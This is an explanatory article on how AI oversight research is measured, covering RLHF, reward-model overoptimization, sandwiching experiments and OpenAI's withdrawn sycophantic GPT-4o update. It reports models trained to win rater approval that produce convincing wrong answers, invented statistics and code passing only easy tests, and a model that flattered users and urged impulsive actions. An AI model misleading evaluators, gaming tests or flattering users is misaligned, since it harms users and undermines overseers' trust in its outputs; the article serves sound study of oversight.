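# Measuring progress in the oversight of language models

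## What a study of AI oversight measures

Oversight of a language model means judging what the model produces and using those judgements to train, correct or stop it. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, has learned from a very large body of writing to continue a text. Nobody can write down in code what makes a summary faithful or a piece of advice sound, so developers rely on people, and increasingly on other models, to recognise good work. This works only while the judge can tell good output from bad, which becomes less certain as models take on harder tasks. Research on scalable oversight looks for ways to supervise an AI system reliably even when it outperforms its supervisors on the task. In much of this research, experimenters set a weaker judge to supervise a stronger model and count how often the judge is right. The meaning of that count depends on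 choices they made beforehand.

### How human ratings train a model

Human judgement shapes a model largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). After pretraining, a model only predicts likely text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes prompting an untuned Llama model from Meta with the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006. The model gave the right name, then continued with text about executive orders, online gambling law and the rights of plant breeders.

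The standard remedy has three steps. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used them to retrain its model GPT-3 as InstructGPT. The researchers hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers, and trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. Next, the contractors ranked alternative outputs for the same prompt, over about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which output a person would prefer. Finally, InstructGPT answered prompts from a further set of 31,000, the reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted InstructGPT to make high-scoring answers more likely. Because the reward model replaced human raters in this last step, it could pass on their systematic errors to InstructGPT.

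The method had a large effect. Labelers preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. But this comparison measured what labelers liked, and Ouyang and colleagues say they aligned the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labelers and researchers.

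In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), OpenAI researchers had already encountered the problem of checking the raters. When picking the best of four outputs, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time. They agreed with their hired labelers only 38% of the time on one task and 46% on another, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. They also warned against testing a model with the same people whose ratings trained it. A good result on such a test shows that the model fits the ratings, but it doesn't show whether the ratings capture anything worth having, which has to be checked against an outside standard.

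RLHF is now one part of a longer process. According to Lambert, developers combine it with training on example answers and with reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards. The latter replaces the human rating with an automatic check, such as comparing a final number with the known solution, but only for tasks where such a check exists.

### Two meanings of scalable oversight

The term "scalable oversight" goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei and colleagues, where the problem was a lack of time for thorough evaluation. Their example is a robot that cleans an office. Ideally, its training would reward whatever would please a user who spent a few hours inspecting the result. Nobody has a few hours for every training run, so the robot learns from signals that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible, and it may sweep the mess under the rug. The paper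 proposes experiments that show a learning system its reward on only a random tenth of its attempts and test whether it learns nearly as fast as with full feedback.

In that version of the problem, a supervisor can always reach the right verdict with enough time and effort. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) instead considered systems that may outperform their supervisors on most of the skills a task needs. A few more hours of inspection may not be enough to judge such a system's work. The talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* gives the reason to expect this difficulty: as AI progresses, models can do harder tasks, but the difficulty of the tasks humans can reliably evaluate doesn't rise.

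Both meanings remain in use, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) presents both. Google DeepMind researchers prefer the name "amplified oversight" for the later meaning, because "scalable" also suggests checking a large number of outputs. *Confirmation bias* (2025) summarizes the later meaning as protocols by which a weaker system can reliably supervise a stronger one. The experiments on chat, critique and debate mostly belong to this meaning, and they test prototypes. *Comprehension Audits* reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production.

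### Capability and alignment

A model can fail at a task because it lacks the necessary knowledge or because its answers don't reflect the knowledge it has. Ajeya Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* illustrates the second problem with GPT-3 and medical advice. GPT-3 had been trained on a large amount of text about symptoms and remedies, probably enough to give better advice than strangers on an internet forum. But when given a question about an illness, it tended to continue the text as a random internet user might.

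Under Bowman and colleagues' working definition, a model is capable of a task if some small-to-moderate intervention would make it perform well, such as further training on a moderate number of good examples or a prompt that contains a few. It is misaligned on the task if it is capable in this sense but still performs badly when someone simply asks. Their test model answered 57.2% of a set of multiple-choice exam questions correctly when simply asked, and 61.9% when the prompt included five solved examples. This gap of under five points is weak evidence of misalignment, as they more or less concede. They give more weight to the finding that people who questioned the model at length got considerably better answers from it.

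"Misaligned" here implies nothing about motives. Misalignment is also a matter of degree, since no sharp line separates a moderate intervention from a large one. Distinguishing it from a lack of capability is still useful in an experiment. If the model lacks the knowledge, no protocol will extract it, so a poor result is evidence about the model's capability, not about the researchers' oversight.

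Oversight research can overlap with capabilities research, because a protocol that draws better answers out of a model also makes the model more useful. Some people go further and argue that scalable oversight is just late-stage capabilities work, since getting a superhuman system to do what people want is so broad a goal. *Safetywashing* (2024) lists this objection among the arguments on both sides that it labels dubious. An experimenter can rule out a stronger model as the source of a gain by holding the model constant and changing only the protocol.

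### Five choices in every design

An AI oversight experiment needs a task, an overseer, a model to supervise, a protocol and an answer key. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) is a convenient example because it reports all five in detail. The task was to decide whether a sentence written by Gemini, Google's language model, was factually accurate.

The task must be hard for the overseer but feasible for the model, and it must already have reliable answers. The need for reliable answers strongly affects the choice of task. Jain and colleagues tested single sentences instead of whole responses because high-quality answers were easier to collect for sentences. Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, used 100 grade-school arithmetic problems, which come with solutions.

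The overseer may be a person or a weaker model. Jain and colleagues recruited online workers screened for general competence but not for skill in fact-checking, while Sudhir and colleagues used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. A model costs little to run and can be tested on the same case a thousand times under slightly different conditions, but its errors may differ from a person's.

Choosing the supervised model also determines the capability gap, the difference in ability between model and overseer on the task. Researchers can use a larger model, or they can create a gap by letting the model read a document that the overseer never sees. Sudhir and colleagues gave some of their models a calculator and gave the judge none. Such artificial gaps are easy to control, but a judge without a calculator may not be in the same position as a person overseeing a system that reasons better than any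 human. Researchers must also decide whether the model tries to help or is told to argue for a wrong answer.

The protocol determines what the overseer sees and may do. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides to the overseer, while in consultancy a single AI argues for one answer. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) compares the two while varying the task and the capability gap between the AI and the overseer. Small differences in presentation can matter as much as the choice between protocols such as debate and consultancy. Jain and colleagues showed different groups of workers nine versions of help from the same fact-checking AI, with more or less of its search results, quoted evidence, reasoning, verdict and stated confidence. One version, which showed search results and quoted evidence but no reasoning or verdict, improved accuracy by a statistically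 significant margin.

The answer key is the set of correct answers or expert verdicts that the overseer does not see while judging. Here it came from high-quality human raters, so when those raters were wrong, anyone who disagreed with them was marked wrong. Scoring rules also affect the results. Jain and colleagues counted "unsupported" and "disputed" as "inaccurate", and treated "can't confidently assess" as an error, which penalises raters for admitting uncertainty.

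### Three comparisons

An accuracy figure for an overseer with AI help means little unless it is compared with the accuracy of the same kind of overseer without help, the model alone, and an expert. In a study by Jain and colleagues, for example, an AI rated every sentence several times, and its confidence was the share of attempts that reached the same verdict. Human ratings replaced the AI's for the 280 of 1,918 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower.

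| Who rated | All 1,918 sentences | The 280 low-confidence sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided people, majority vote | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| AI alone | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| AI, with unaided people on the 280 | 89.3% | 71.3% |
| AI, with people who saw its evidence on the 280 | 91.3% | 84.5% |

Comparing aided with unaided overseers isolates the effect of the help only if nothing else changed. But the unaided ratings in the table come from a first wave of work, and the aided ones come from a later wave open to people who had already taken part and had some practice. Jain and colleagues also ran a cleaner test, with separate groups working over the same period. In that test, individual accuracy on the 280 sentences rose from 69.3% without help to 73.3% with evidence. Chance alone would produce a difference that large roughly one time in forty, and testing nine versions of the help made it more likely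 that at least one would show such a difference by chance. The effect is probably real, but the evidence for it is not strong.

The comparison with the model alone reveals deference, which is accepting the model's answer without an independent reason to believe it. If an overseer scores 75% alone and 87% with help, but the model scores 88% by itself, the gain may come from deference. Sudhir and colleagues give an extreme example, an imaginary protocol called OpenTrust in which the AI picks an answer and the judge always believes it. Current models mostly pick the right answer, so with a weak judge and a strong model OpenTrust would beat any real protocol on accuracy, although it involves no oversight.

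Beating the model can be difficult. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats it as the standard for well-designed assistance, but warns that a rater who receives a persuasive explanation might always defer. *READY or Not* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which combinations of human and AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. These findings make the 89.3% and 91.3% in the table notable. The whole gain comes from the 280 sentences on which people were already better than the AI. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cut-off because it gave nearly the best result on these same sentences, which somewhat inflates the figure, but a range of other cut-offs also beat the AI.

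Average accuracy can hide deference to the AI, so it helps to separate the cases where the AI was right from those where it was wrong. On low-confidence sentences that the AI had judged correctly, workers who saw its reasoning and verdict reached 84% to 86% accuracy, against 71.3% for unaided workers. Where the AI was wrong, they did significantly worse than unaided workers, and the two effects roughly cancelled. Workers who saw only evidence gained less when the AI was right, reaching 79.3%, but did no worse than unaided workers when it was wrong.

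Sudhir and colleagues prefer to replace accuracy with a measure of whether honesty pays, the agent score difference:

ASD = log *p*(true) − log *p*(false)

The score is ln *p*(true) − ln *p*(false), where *p*(true) is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after an AI argues for it, and *p*(false) is the probability that the judge gives the false answer after an AI argues for that. If the judge believes the honest AI with probability 0.8 and the lying one with probability 0.6, the score is about 0.29. Under OpenTrust, the judge always gives the answer the AI argues for, so both probabilities are 1. The score is then zero, which is correct because OpenTrust gives honesty no advantage over lying. Using this measure requires making a model lie on request, and the result is only as good as the model's imitation of a dishonest AI.

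The expert ceiling shows how much is left to gain. In the study by Bowman and colleagues, aided participants scored 78% on exam questions where a published estimate put a committee of experts at 90%, so the help closed only part of the gap. Jain and colleagues have no separate expert score, so their answer key serves as the ceiling. At 91.3% accuracy, about one verdict in eleven still disagrees with it.

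### A good score and progress

Each of these figures describes one overseer and one model at one time. Progress in oversight means that the score holds or rises as the capability gap grows. To test for it, researchers keep the overseer and protocol fixed and measure the score with more capable models. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels (2025) treats the probability of successful oversight as a function of the overseer's capability and that of the system being overseen.

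A rising score doesn't by itself show that oversight is improving, so each aided score has to be compared with the model's score alone. Suppose an overseer scores 60% alone and 80% with the help of a model that scores 70%. If a stronger model then scores 90% and the overseer aided by it also scores 90%, the aided score has risen ten points, but the overseer no longer adds anything to the model's score. That may do no harm as long as the model is honest, but the protocol no longer protects anyone if it isn't.

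Results can also change when the overseer changes. When Jain and colleagues went back to their pool of workers for a third wave, unaided individual accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The evidence display that had helped before no longer made a significant difference, and the version with the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now made people less accurate.

Developers meet the same problem outside the laboratory. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model built for long-running tasks. The model failed in ways that the company's existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured, so OpenAI paused access and wrote new ones.

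### Where the answer key comes from

Scalable oversight is meant for tasks where nobody can judge the answers, so these tasks have no answer key. Almost every experiment therefore substitutes a task that experts have already settled and gives it to an overseer who is weaker than the experts. Researchers can then find the overseer's mistakes without waiting for their consequences, but they must infer from the results how well oversight would work on tasks without a key. Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that mechanisms that do well in their benchmark may work only where the truth is available. Capabilities may also develop differently on the two kinds of task. OpenAI has said of its own training that current algorithms generally improve easily measured capabilities faster than those that are hard to quantify, so a capability gap observed on tasks with a key may be a poor guide to the gap elsewhere.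 Adding participants or questions would make the scores on tasks with a key more precise, but it would not make it any safer to generalize from them to tasks without one.

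## Human preference ratings checked against correct answers

Developers rely heavily on preference ratings to show that a language model has improved. A rater reads two responses and picks the better one, which doesn't require an answer key. On some tasks, researchers do have the correct answers, so they can track both approval and correctness as training changes the model. The two don't always change together.

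### What preference measures record

A win rate is the share of comparisons in which raters prefer one model's response to another's. Chatbot Arena, a public website, collects many such comparisons by having users enter a prompt, read two models' answers and vote. Companies train models on these votes and use them in advertising. Wen, Zhong and colleagues point out in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) that the voters are often anonymous and untrained and may spend only a minute on a vote. A win rate is also relative, so one answer can win even when both are wrong.

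Researchers can instead ask whether a single output is correct, which gives an approval rate. Let *c* be the share of outputs that are correct, *t* the share of correct outputs that raters accept, and *f* the share of wrong outputs that they accept. Then

approval = *c* · *t* + (1 − *c*) · *f*

If half of a model's outputs are correct, and raters approve 70% of the correct outputs and 40% of the wrong ones, they approve 55% overall. If training then makes the wrong outputs more convincing, so that raters approve 65% of them, overall approval rises to 67.5%, even though the model is still right half the time.

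High agreement among raters doesn't rule this out, because people who share a bias agree with each other. When Wen and colleagues asked experienced Python programmers whether programs worked, the programmers' verdicts correlated at 0.63 with one another but only at 0.49 with the results of a full set of tests. (A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match, and 0 would be no relationship.) Error bars don't rule out a shared bias either. The *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026), a monthly newsletter, describes a method called DMLRANK that attaches uncertainty estimates to rankings built from pairwise preferences. Such estimates show how far a ranking might shift with another sample of votes, but a bias common to all the voters would be present in every sample.

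A reward model's accuracy is the share of held-out comparisons, kept back from its training, on which it ranks the responses as the label does. Most reward models give each response a score *r* and turn scores into predictions with the Bradley–Terry formula, which Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, also use:

*p*(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂))

If the first response scores one point higher than the second, the predicted chance that raters prefer it is 73%. With a two-point difference, the chance is 88%. Adding ten points to every score doesn't change any of the predictions, so a score by itself doesn't show whether an answer is good enough.

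Accuracy also depends on where the labels came from. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) used models from 2025 to judge paired responses. GPT-5 in its thinking mode matched 92.6% of the labels in RewardBench 2, which come mostly from checks on the answers themselves, but only 64.7% in PPE-Preference, where the labels are human preferences. Gemini 3 Pro reached 92.0% and 62.7%. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters did almost as well as Gemini on the human preferences, at 61.5%, where guessing would give 50%. We can't tell from accuracy alone whether these models miss something that people value or people's preferences differ so much that no judge could predict them well.

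### Optimising against a stand-in for the rater

A preference measure is less reliable when used for training than for testing, because training selects for whatever scores well. Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) set out to measure the size of this effect in preference training.

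Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project in place of human raters, because collecting human ratings at every step would have cost too much. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used the labels to train smaller proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and recorded how both the proxy and the gold model scored its answers.

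They optimised in two ways, best-of-*n* sampling and reinforcement learning. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model writes *n* answers and the one the proxy scores highest is selected. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. They defined the distance *d* that either method had moved the output from its starting point as the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions.

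The proxy score went on rising with more optimisation, while the gold score rose, levelled off and fell. Two formulas fit the gold score *R*, counted from zero at the start:

Best-of-*n*: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*)

Reinforcement learning: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*)

α is the initial gain, and β is the rate at which the proxy's errors reduce it. The first formula peaks at *d* = α/(2β), where its slope is zero, and the gain falls back to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues found both formulas by trial and error rather than from theory. But they chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000 and then tested it up to *n* = 60,000, so its good fit extends to data they had not used to choose it.

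A larger proxy had a smaller β, so the decline came later and was milder. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Developers often add a penalty for drifting from the starting model, but in this experiment the penalty only had the same effect as stopping training early.

Answer length shows how the decline can happen. If longer answers happen to be better throughout the proxy's training data, the proxy learns to reward length. Optimisation then produces answers longer than any in that data, at lengths where adding more no longer helps.

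The pattern has held up in later work. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, with win rates judged by GPT-4 as the gold measure. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, and asked how much the amount of preference data matters. The attainable gain grew roughly as

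√min(log *M*, *K*)

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* the KL divergence allowed. Once *K* passes log *M*, more optimisation brings no further gain and risks over-optimising. More data helps very slowly: in this simplified form, going from 1,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by about a third.

None of these experiments measured correctness, however. The gold model in the original study was trained on human ratings, so its score predicts human approval, and the proxy only approximates that prediction. Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation, since labellers may choose answers that only appear to match what they want. A developer who collects fresh human ratings could notice the gold score falling, but would still miss errors that convince the raters too.

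### Wrong answers that raters accept

Wen and colleagues looked for such errors using human judges and two tasks with answer keys. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and argued for its choice. Three to five people working without a time limit supplied the answer key. In the second, a model wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed every test supplied with the problem (34 on average).

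The researchers trained a separate 7-billion-parameter model for each task, first to imitate worked examples and then with reinforcement learning. For the question-answering task, they tried two reward models, one trained on Chatbot Arena votes and the other on earlier human judgements of arguments for this kind of question. For programming, they had too few ratings to train a reward model. Raters in a pilot study had usually checked a program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests.

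The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students with Python experience to evaluate the outputs. The readers had the passage in front of them and three minutes per answer. The students had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. None of the evaluators knew whether an output came from before or after the reinforcement learning.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
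|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely increased in any of the three setups. The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which problems it failed can't explain the rise. With the task-specific reward model, raters ended up wrong on 58.5% of the questions, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. In programming, approval and the error rate rose by almost the same amount. If correctness had stayed exactly constant, nearly all the additional approvals would have gone to programs that did not work.

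The raters don't seem to have become careless, since they spent slightly longer on the programs written after training (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. But these programs were harder to read, so raters relied on their own tests, which the programs passed. In one case, the trained model's program passed all of the rater's tests but only 26.8% of the official ones. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests, but its clear structure made its error easy to find. When answering the questions, the trained model contradicted itself less often and supported wrong answers with invented statistics that looked authoritative.

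Some features of the design made this outcome more likely. The listed training inputs for the question task include the question and the two answers but not the passage. A model that cannot read the passage has little room to become more correct, though some of its arguments quote the text, so it is unclear how strictly the passage was withheld. The programming reward involved no human judgement and encouraged the model to specialise in easy tests. The programming result also depends on ten raters and only just reached conventional statistical significance (p = 0.049, against 0.003 for each of the question setups).

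In a control experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for agreeing with the answer key. Correctness increased, and raters accepted far fewer wrong outputs than after the preference-style training. The convincing errors therefore depended on the choice of reward, not only on the use of reinforcement learning. On the questions, however, raters' approval barely rose even though the answers had improved. The model had no incentive to explain itself well, and raters often chose "unsure".

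### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI had a related problem in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company completed the release on Friday 25 April, could see by Sunday that the behaviour was unacceptable, and began restoring an earlier version on Monday.

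The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new training reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thought that user feedback had probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI published no experiment that separates these causes, so outsiders cannot tell how much the thumbs data contributed.

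Before the launch, OpenAI's tests on fixed datasets generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more worried about tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. No test in the release process measured sycophancy either. OpenAI gave the favourable dataset and A/B results more weight than the testers' impressions, and later described this as the wrong call.

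Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the behaviour clearly contradicted the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, which has a section against sycophancy. After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give hands-on testing more weight, and let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good.

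OpenAI's shorter first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. That may catch flattery that people tire of, but long-term satisfaction is still a form of approval, and a user who took bad advice may never find out it was bad.

### Whether benchmark accuracy predicts the trained model

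People choosing a reward model want to know whether it will train a good model, and running a benchmark is much cheaper than a full training run. Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 from 1,865 prompts, most with one correct response and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25%. The best reward model they tested averaged 84.1% overall but scored only 66.3% on following precise instructions, such as avoiding the letter "u".

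RewardBench 2 predicts well how a reward model will perform when choosing among finished answers. In one test, a language model wrote 16 answers to each of a large set of test questions, and each of 113 reward models chose the answer it scored highest. The reward models' average scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the test scores of the answers they chose. *RM-Bench* (2024) had reported a similar relation for code and mathematics.

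Reinforcement learning gave a different result. Malik and colleagues trained the same starting model with 17 reward models. Its average over nine tests rose from 54.1 to around 60 with every reasonably good reward model, whether the reward model had scored 49.8 or 68.5 on the benchmark. Some of the highest-scoring reward models often failed to improve the model because they had been built from a different base model than the one being trained.

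How well the benchmark matches the task also matters. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) also trained with 17 reward models, on multilingual prompts. Accuracy on a general multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in the results, while accuracy on the paper's own cultural awareness benchmark explained over 60%. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top reward models, scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the performance of the models trained with them.

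Lai and colleagues compared two reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, that scored within a percentage point of each other on three benchmarks. When each was used to train the same 8-billion-parameter model, the reward rose steadily in both runs, but one trained model improved and the other collapsed. They attribute the difference to the reward models' reasoning. Both reward models write out a justification before they choose, and a correct choice can have an unsound justification. In their illustration, someone confides that a presentation went terribly, and the reward model correctly prefers the kinder reply, but its justification is that the reply has bullet points. Judged against reference explanations for the HelpSteer3 benchmark, the justifications were unsound for 59.0% of RRM-32B's correct choices and 40.0% of Qwen3-14B's.

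Across the reward models in the training runs, accuracy alone had a correlation of only 0.22 to 0.38 with the trained model's performance, while a score that also required a sound justification had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.96. The comparison is limited because it covers only a handful of reward models, whose HelpSteer3 accuracies all lay between about 73% and 76%. A range that narrow can hide a real relation between accuracy and performance. The same model, Gemini 3 Pro, also wrote the reference explanations and graded the justifications against them.

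In the same experiments, one reward model, trained only to match preference labels, scored 89.2% on RewardBench 2. The 8-billion-parameter model trained with it gained 11 to 27 points on three tests of conversation and general helpfulness, but lost 2 to 9 points on four tests of mathematics, science and coding, where answers can be checked for correctness.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) likewise reports that a higher RewardBench score does not necessarily produce a better trained model. Training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise scores by making answers longer, while answer length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one. This resembles the result with gold and proxy models. Reinforcement learning produces new answers, outside the benchmark's fixed sample, and favors those that the reward model overrates.

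### Where ratings track quality

There is a reasonable case for preference data, based partly on the studies above. The answer key for the reading questions was itself a set of human judgements, made by several people with unlimited time. Before preference training changed the model, the students who had ten minutes and could run code judged 69% of programs correctly. The readers, who had three minutes per answer, did worse, though the tasks also differed. Tools can help too, as search results and quotations did modestly in the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues. AI-written critiques are another aid, although judges with AI help may look mainly for support for what they already believe.

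In the GPT-4o case, the people who knew the intended behaviour best noticed something that did not show up in the user data. User ratings can still be informative, at least when they are negative, because OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

Better raters would not fully solve the problem. In the study by Wen and colleagues, the task-specific reward model was trained on ratings from people who were told to do their best and had no time limit, yet the language model trained with it still misled the later raters badly. The reward model was given the question, the answers and the argument but not the passage, so it could not check a quotation against the text, however careful the ratings had been.

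When a request is purely a matter of taste, such as a birthday poem, the version the person prefers is the better one, and a reward model only needs to predict their choice. RewardBench 2 covers a related case with questions that have several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model does well on these if it scores every correct colour above every wrong answer and gives the correct colours similar scores. Many ordinary requests involve both taste and correctness. A person asking about a symptom can say whether the reply was kind and easy to follow, but someone able to judge the medical advice needs to rate its soundness separately.

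## Experiments in which non-experts supervise a more knowledgeable model

A developer can pay doctors to rate a chatbot's advice on most questions about symptoms. That would stop working if a model came to know more medicine than any doctor. Researchers can simulate that situation now by having people without medical training supervise a model. Doctors take no part until the end, when they score the result. Ajeya Cotra proposed experiments of this kind in 2021 and called them "sandwiching", because the model's ability lies between the non-experts' and the experts'.

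### The sandwiching design

Bowman and colleagues worked out the proposal in detail. In their version, the experts have all the skills and knowledge needed to oversee the model on the chosen task, and they make an honest effort to do so. The model also has most or all of the necessary knowledge, but it performs the task clearly worse than the experts when simply asked to do it. The non-experts understand the task but lack some crucial skill or knowledge, so without help they can't do it reliably or tell whether the model has done so.

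The work runs in two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts try to make the model perform reliably by prompting it, training it further or using other AI tools. They may not get any help from the experts, including anything experts have already written on the subject. They stop when they are convinced the model does the task well. The experts then examine the model and compare it with one they have carefully supervised themselves. In the outer loop, the researchers revise the oversight technique and run the inner loop again. Finally, they judge whether any technique of that type is good enough and, if none is, how often such techniques fail and how much harm the failures would do.

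Researchers use the experts' scores to improve the technique, but they aim for one that no longer needs those scores. It should let non-experts succeed in the inner loop on the first attempt, across many tasks and with increasingly capable models. This standard is demanding because nobody else will tell the non-experts when to stop, so they have to be right and also have good grounds for thinking so.

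In Cotra's medical example, a group of non-clinicians would try to get GPT-3 to give only appropriate health advice, without consulting a clinician or a medical textbook. GPT-3's training text included outdated and debunked medical research, so Bowman and colleagues suggest that the group might ask the same question in many ways and accept only answers that the model gives consistently and supports with consistent, reasonable-sounding evidence. They don't promise that this would always work. If a misconception is common enough in the training text, the model may repeat it however the question is worded.

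Cotra's other examples include people who can't program supervising a model that writes short programs, and people who know only one of two languages supervising a model that translates between them. She expected the non-experts to need some combination of aids, such as models that explain technical terms or summarize relevant papers, and ways of dividing a hard problem among many people.

Critics of the proposal doubted that a general solution was near, because people have long had the same problem with human experts. A business owner knows what a contract should achieve and a lawyer knows the law, yet an owner who also knows the law will usually get a better contract. Another objection is that sandwiching may not suit every task, because it treats the experts' verdict as correct. That is reasonable in medicine, where people mostly agree on what good advice is. On moral questions, the two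 groups may disagree without either lacking knowledge, and it isn't obvious that the non-experts should try to match the experts.

### The 2022 experiment

Nobody had run a sandwiching experiment before 2022, when Bowman and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, tried a simplified version. They wanted to know whether suitable tasks existed and whether plain conversation with a model would help. They used a 52-billion-parameter chat assistant that Anthropic had trained with RLHF to be helpful.

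The participants answered four-option multiple-choice questions from two existing datasets, MMLU and QuALITY. MMLU consists largely of questions from practice tests for school, university and professional exams. The researchers expected the model to know more of the specialised facts than the participants, but to be poor at combining them. QuALITY's questions are about texts of around 5,000 words, mostly short stories, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Participants had only five minutes per question, so they had to rely on the model, which received the full text, to find the relevant parts. For these questions, the time limit created the capability gap, since most college-educated readers could answer them if they were allowed to read the text.

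Surge AI, a data-labelling company, recruited five participants for each collection. Each participant answered 100 questions with the model's help and then a different 100 alone, so any benefit from practice would have raised the unaided scores. Participants wrote their own messages to the model. It received the question only if they typed it in, and they could press a button to clear the conversation. The instructions for the QuALITY task told participants that simply asking the assistant for the answer would get fewer than three quarters of the questions right, and that the researchers hoped for 80 or 90%.

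One participant in each group scored far higher than the others without the model's help. On MMLU, this person scored 84%, while the other four averaged 57%. On QuALITY, one person scored 89%, while the others averaged 49%. Both beat the model's best result, so they didn't fit the role of non-expert, and the researchers excluded them. The researchers suspected that one had an unusual talent for trivia and the other for speed-reading, though they could not fully rule out cheating. The design more or less requires this exclusion, but it also removes the two people the model was least likely to help, which makes the help look more dependable than it may be.

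| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided person | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model, simply asked | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

To get the best prompting result, the researchers had the model write out its reasoning 20 times, used a reward model to pick the highest-scoring attempt, and then asked for an answer based on it. On MMLU they also gave the model five solved examples. The expert figures are rougher than the others. The MMLU figure is a guess at how a committee of specialists would do, and the QuALITY figure comes from people who read without a time limit.

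On both tasks, participants who used the model scored about ten points higher than the model did with its best prompt. Combining the four participants' answers in a vote weighted by their confidence raised the aided scores further, to 78.0% on the MMLU exam questions and 86.0% on QuALITY. The same kind of vote among unaided participants scored 66.0% on MMLU, about the same as the model with its best prompt, and 50.0% on QuALITY.

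These scores come from four people on 100 questions. A different sample of questions could easily have moved an aided score by four to eight points in either direction, depending on how similar the four people's mistakes were. The gain over people working alone is too large to attribute to chance, but smaller differences in the table are less reliable.

### How participants questioned the model

On MMLU, participants learned to trust the model on facts and to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. They found it useful to ask for definitions and individual facts before asking the whole question, so that a wrong answer wouldn't influence them too early. In one conversation, about a deed that allowed only large building plots, the participant asked what each legal term in the answer options meant before asking which applied. Participants also turned each option into a separate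 true-or-false question and cleared the conversation between questions to see whether the model would contradict itself.

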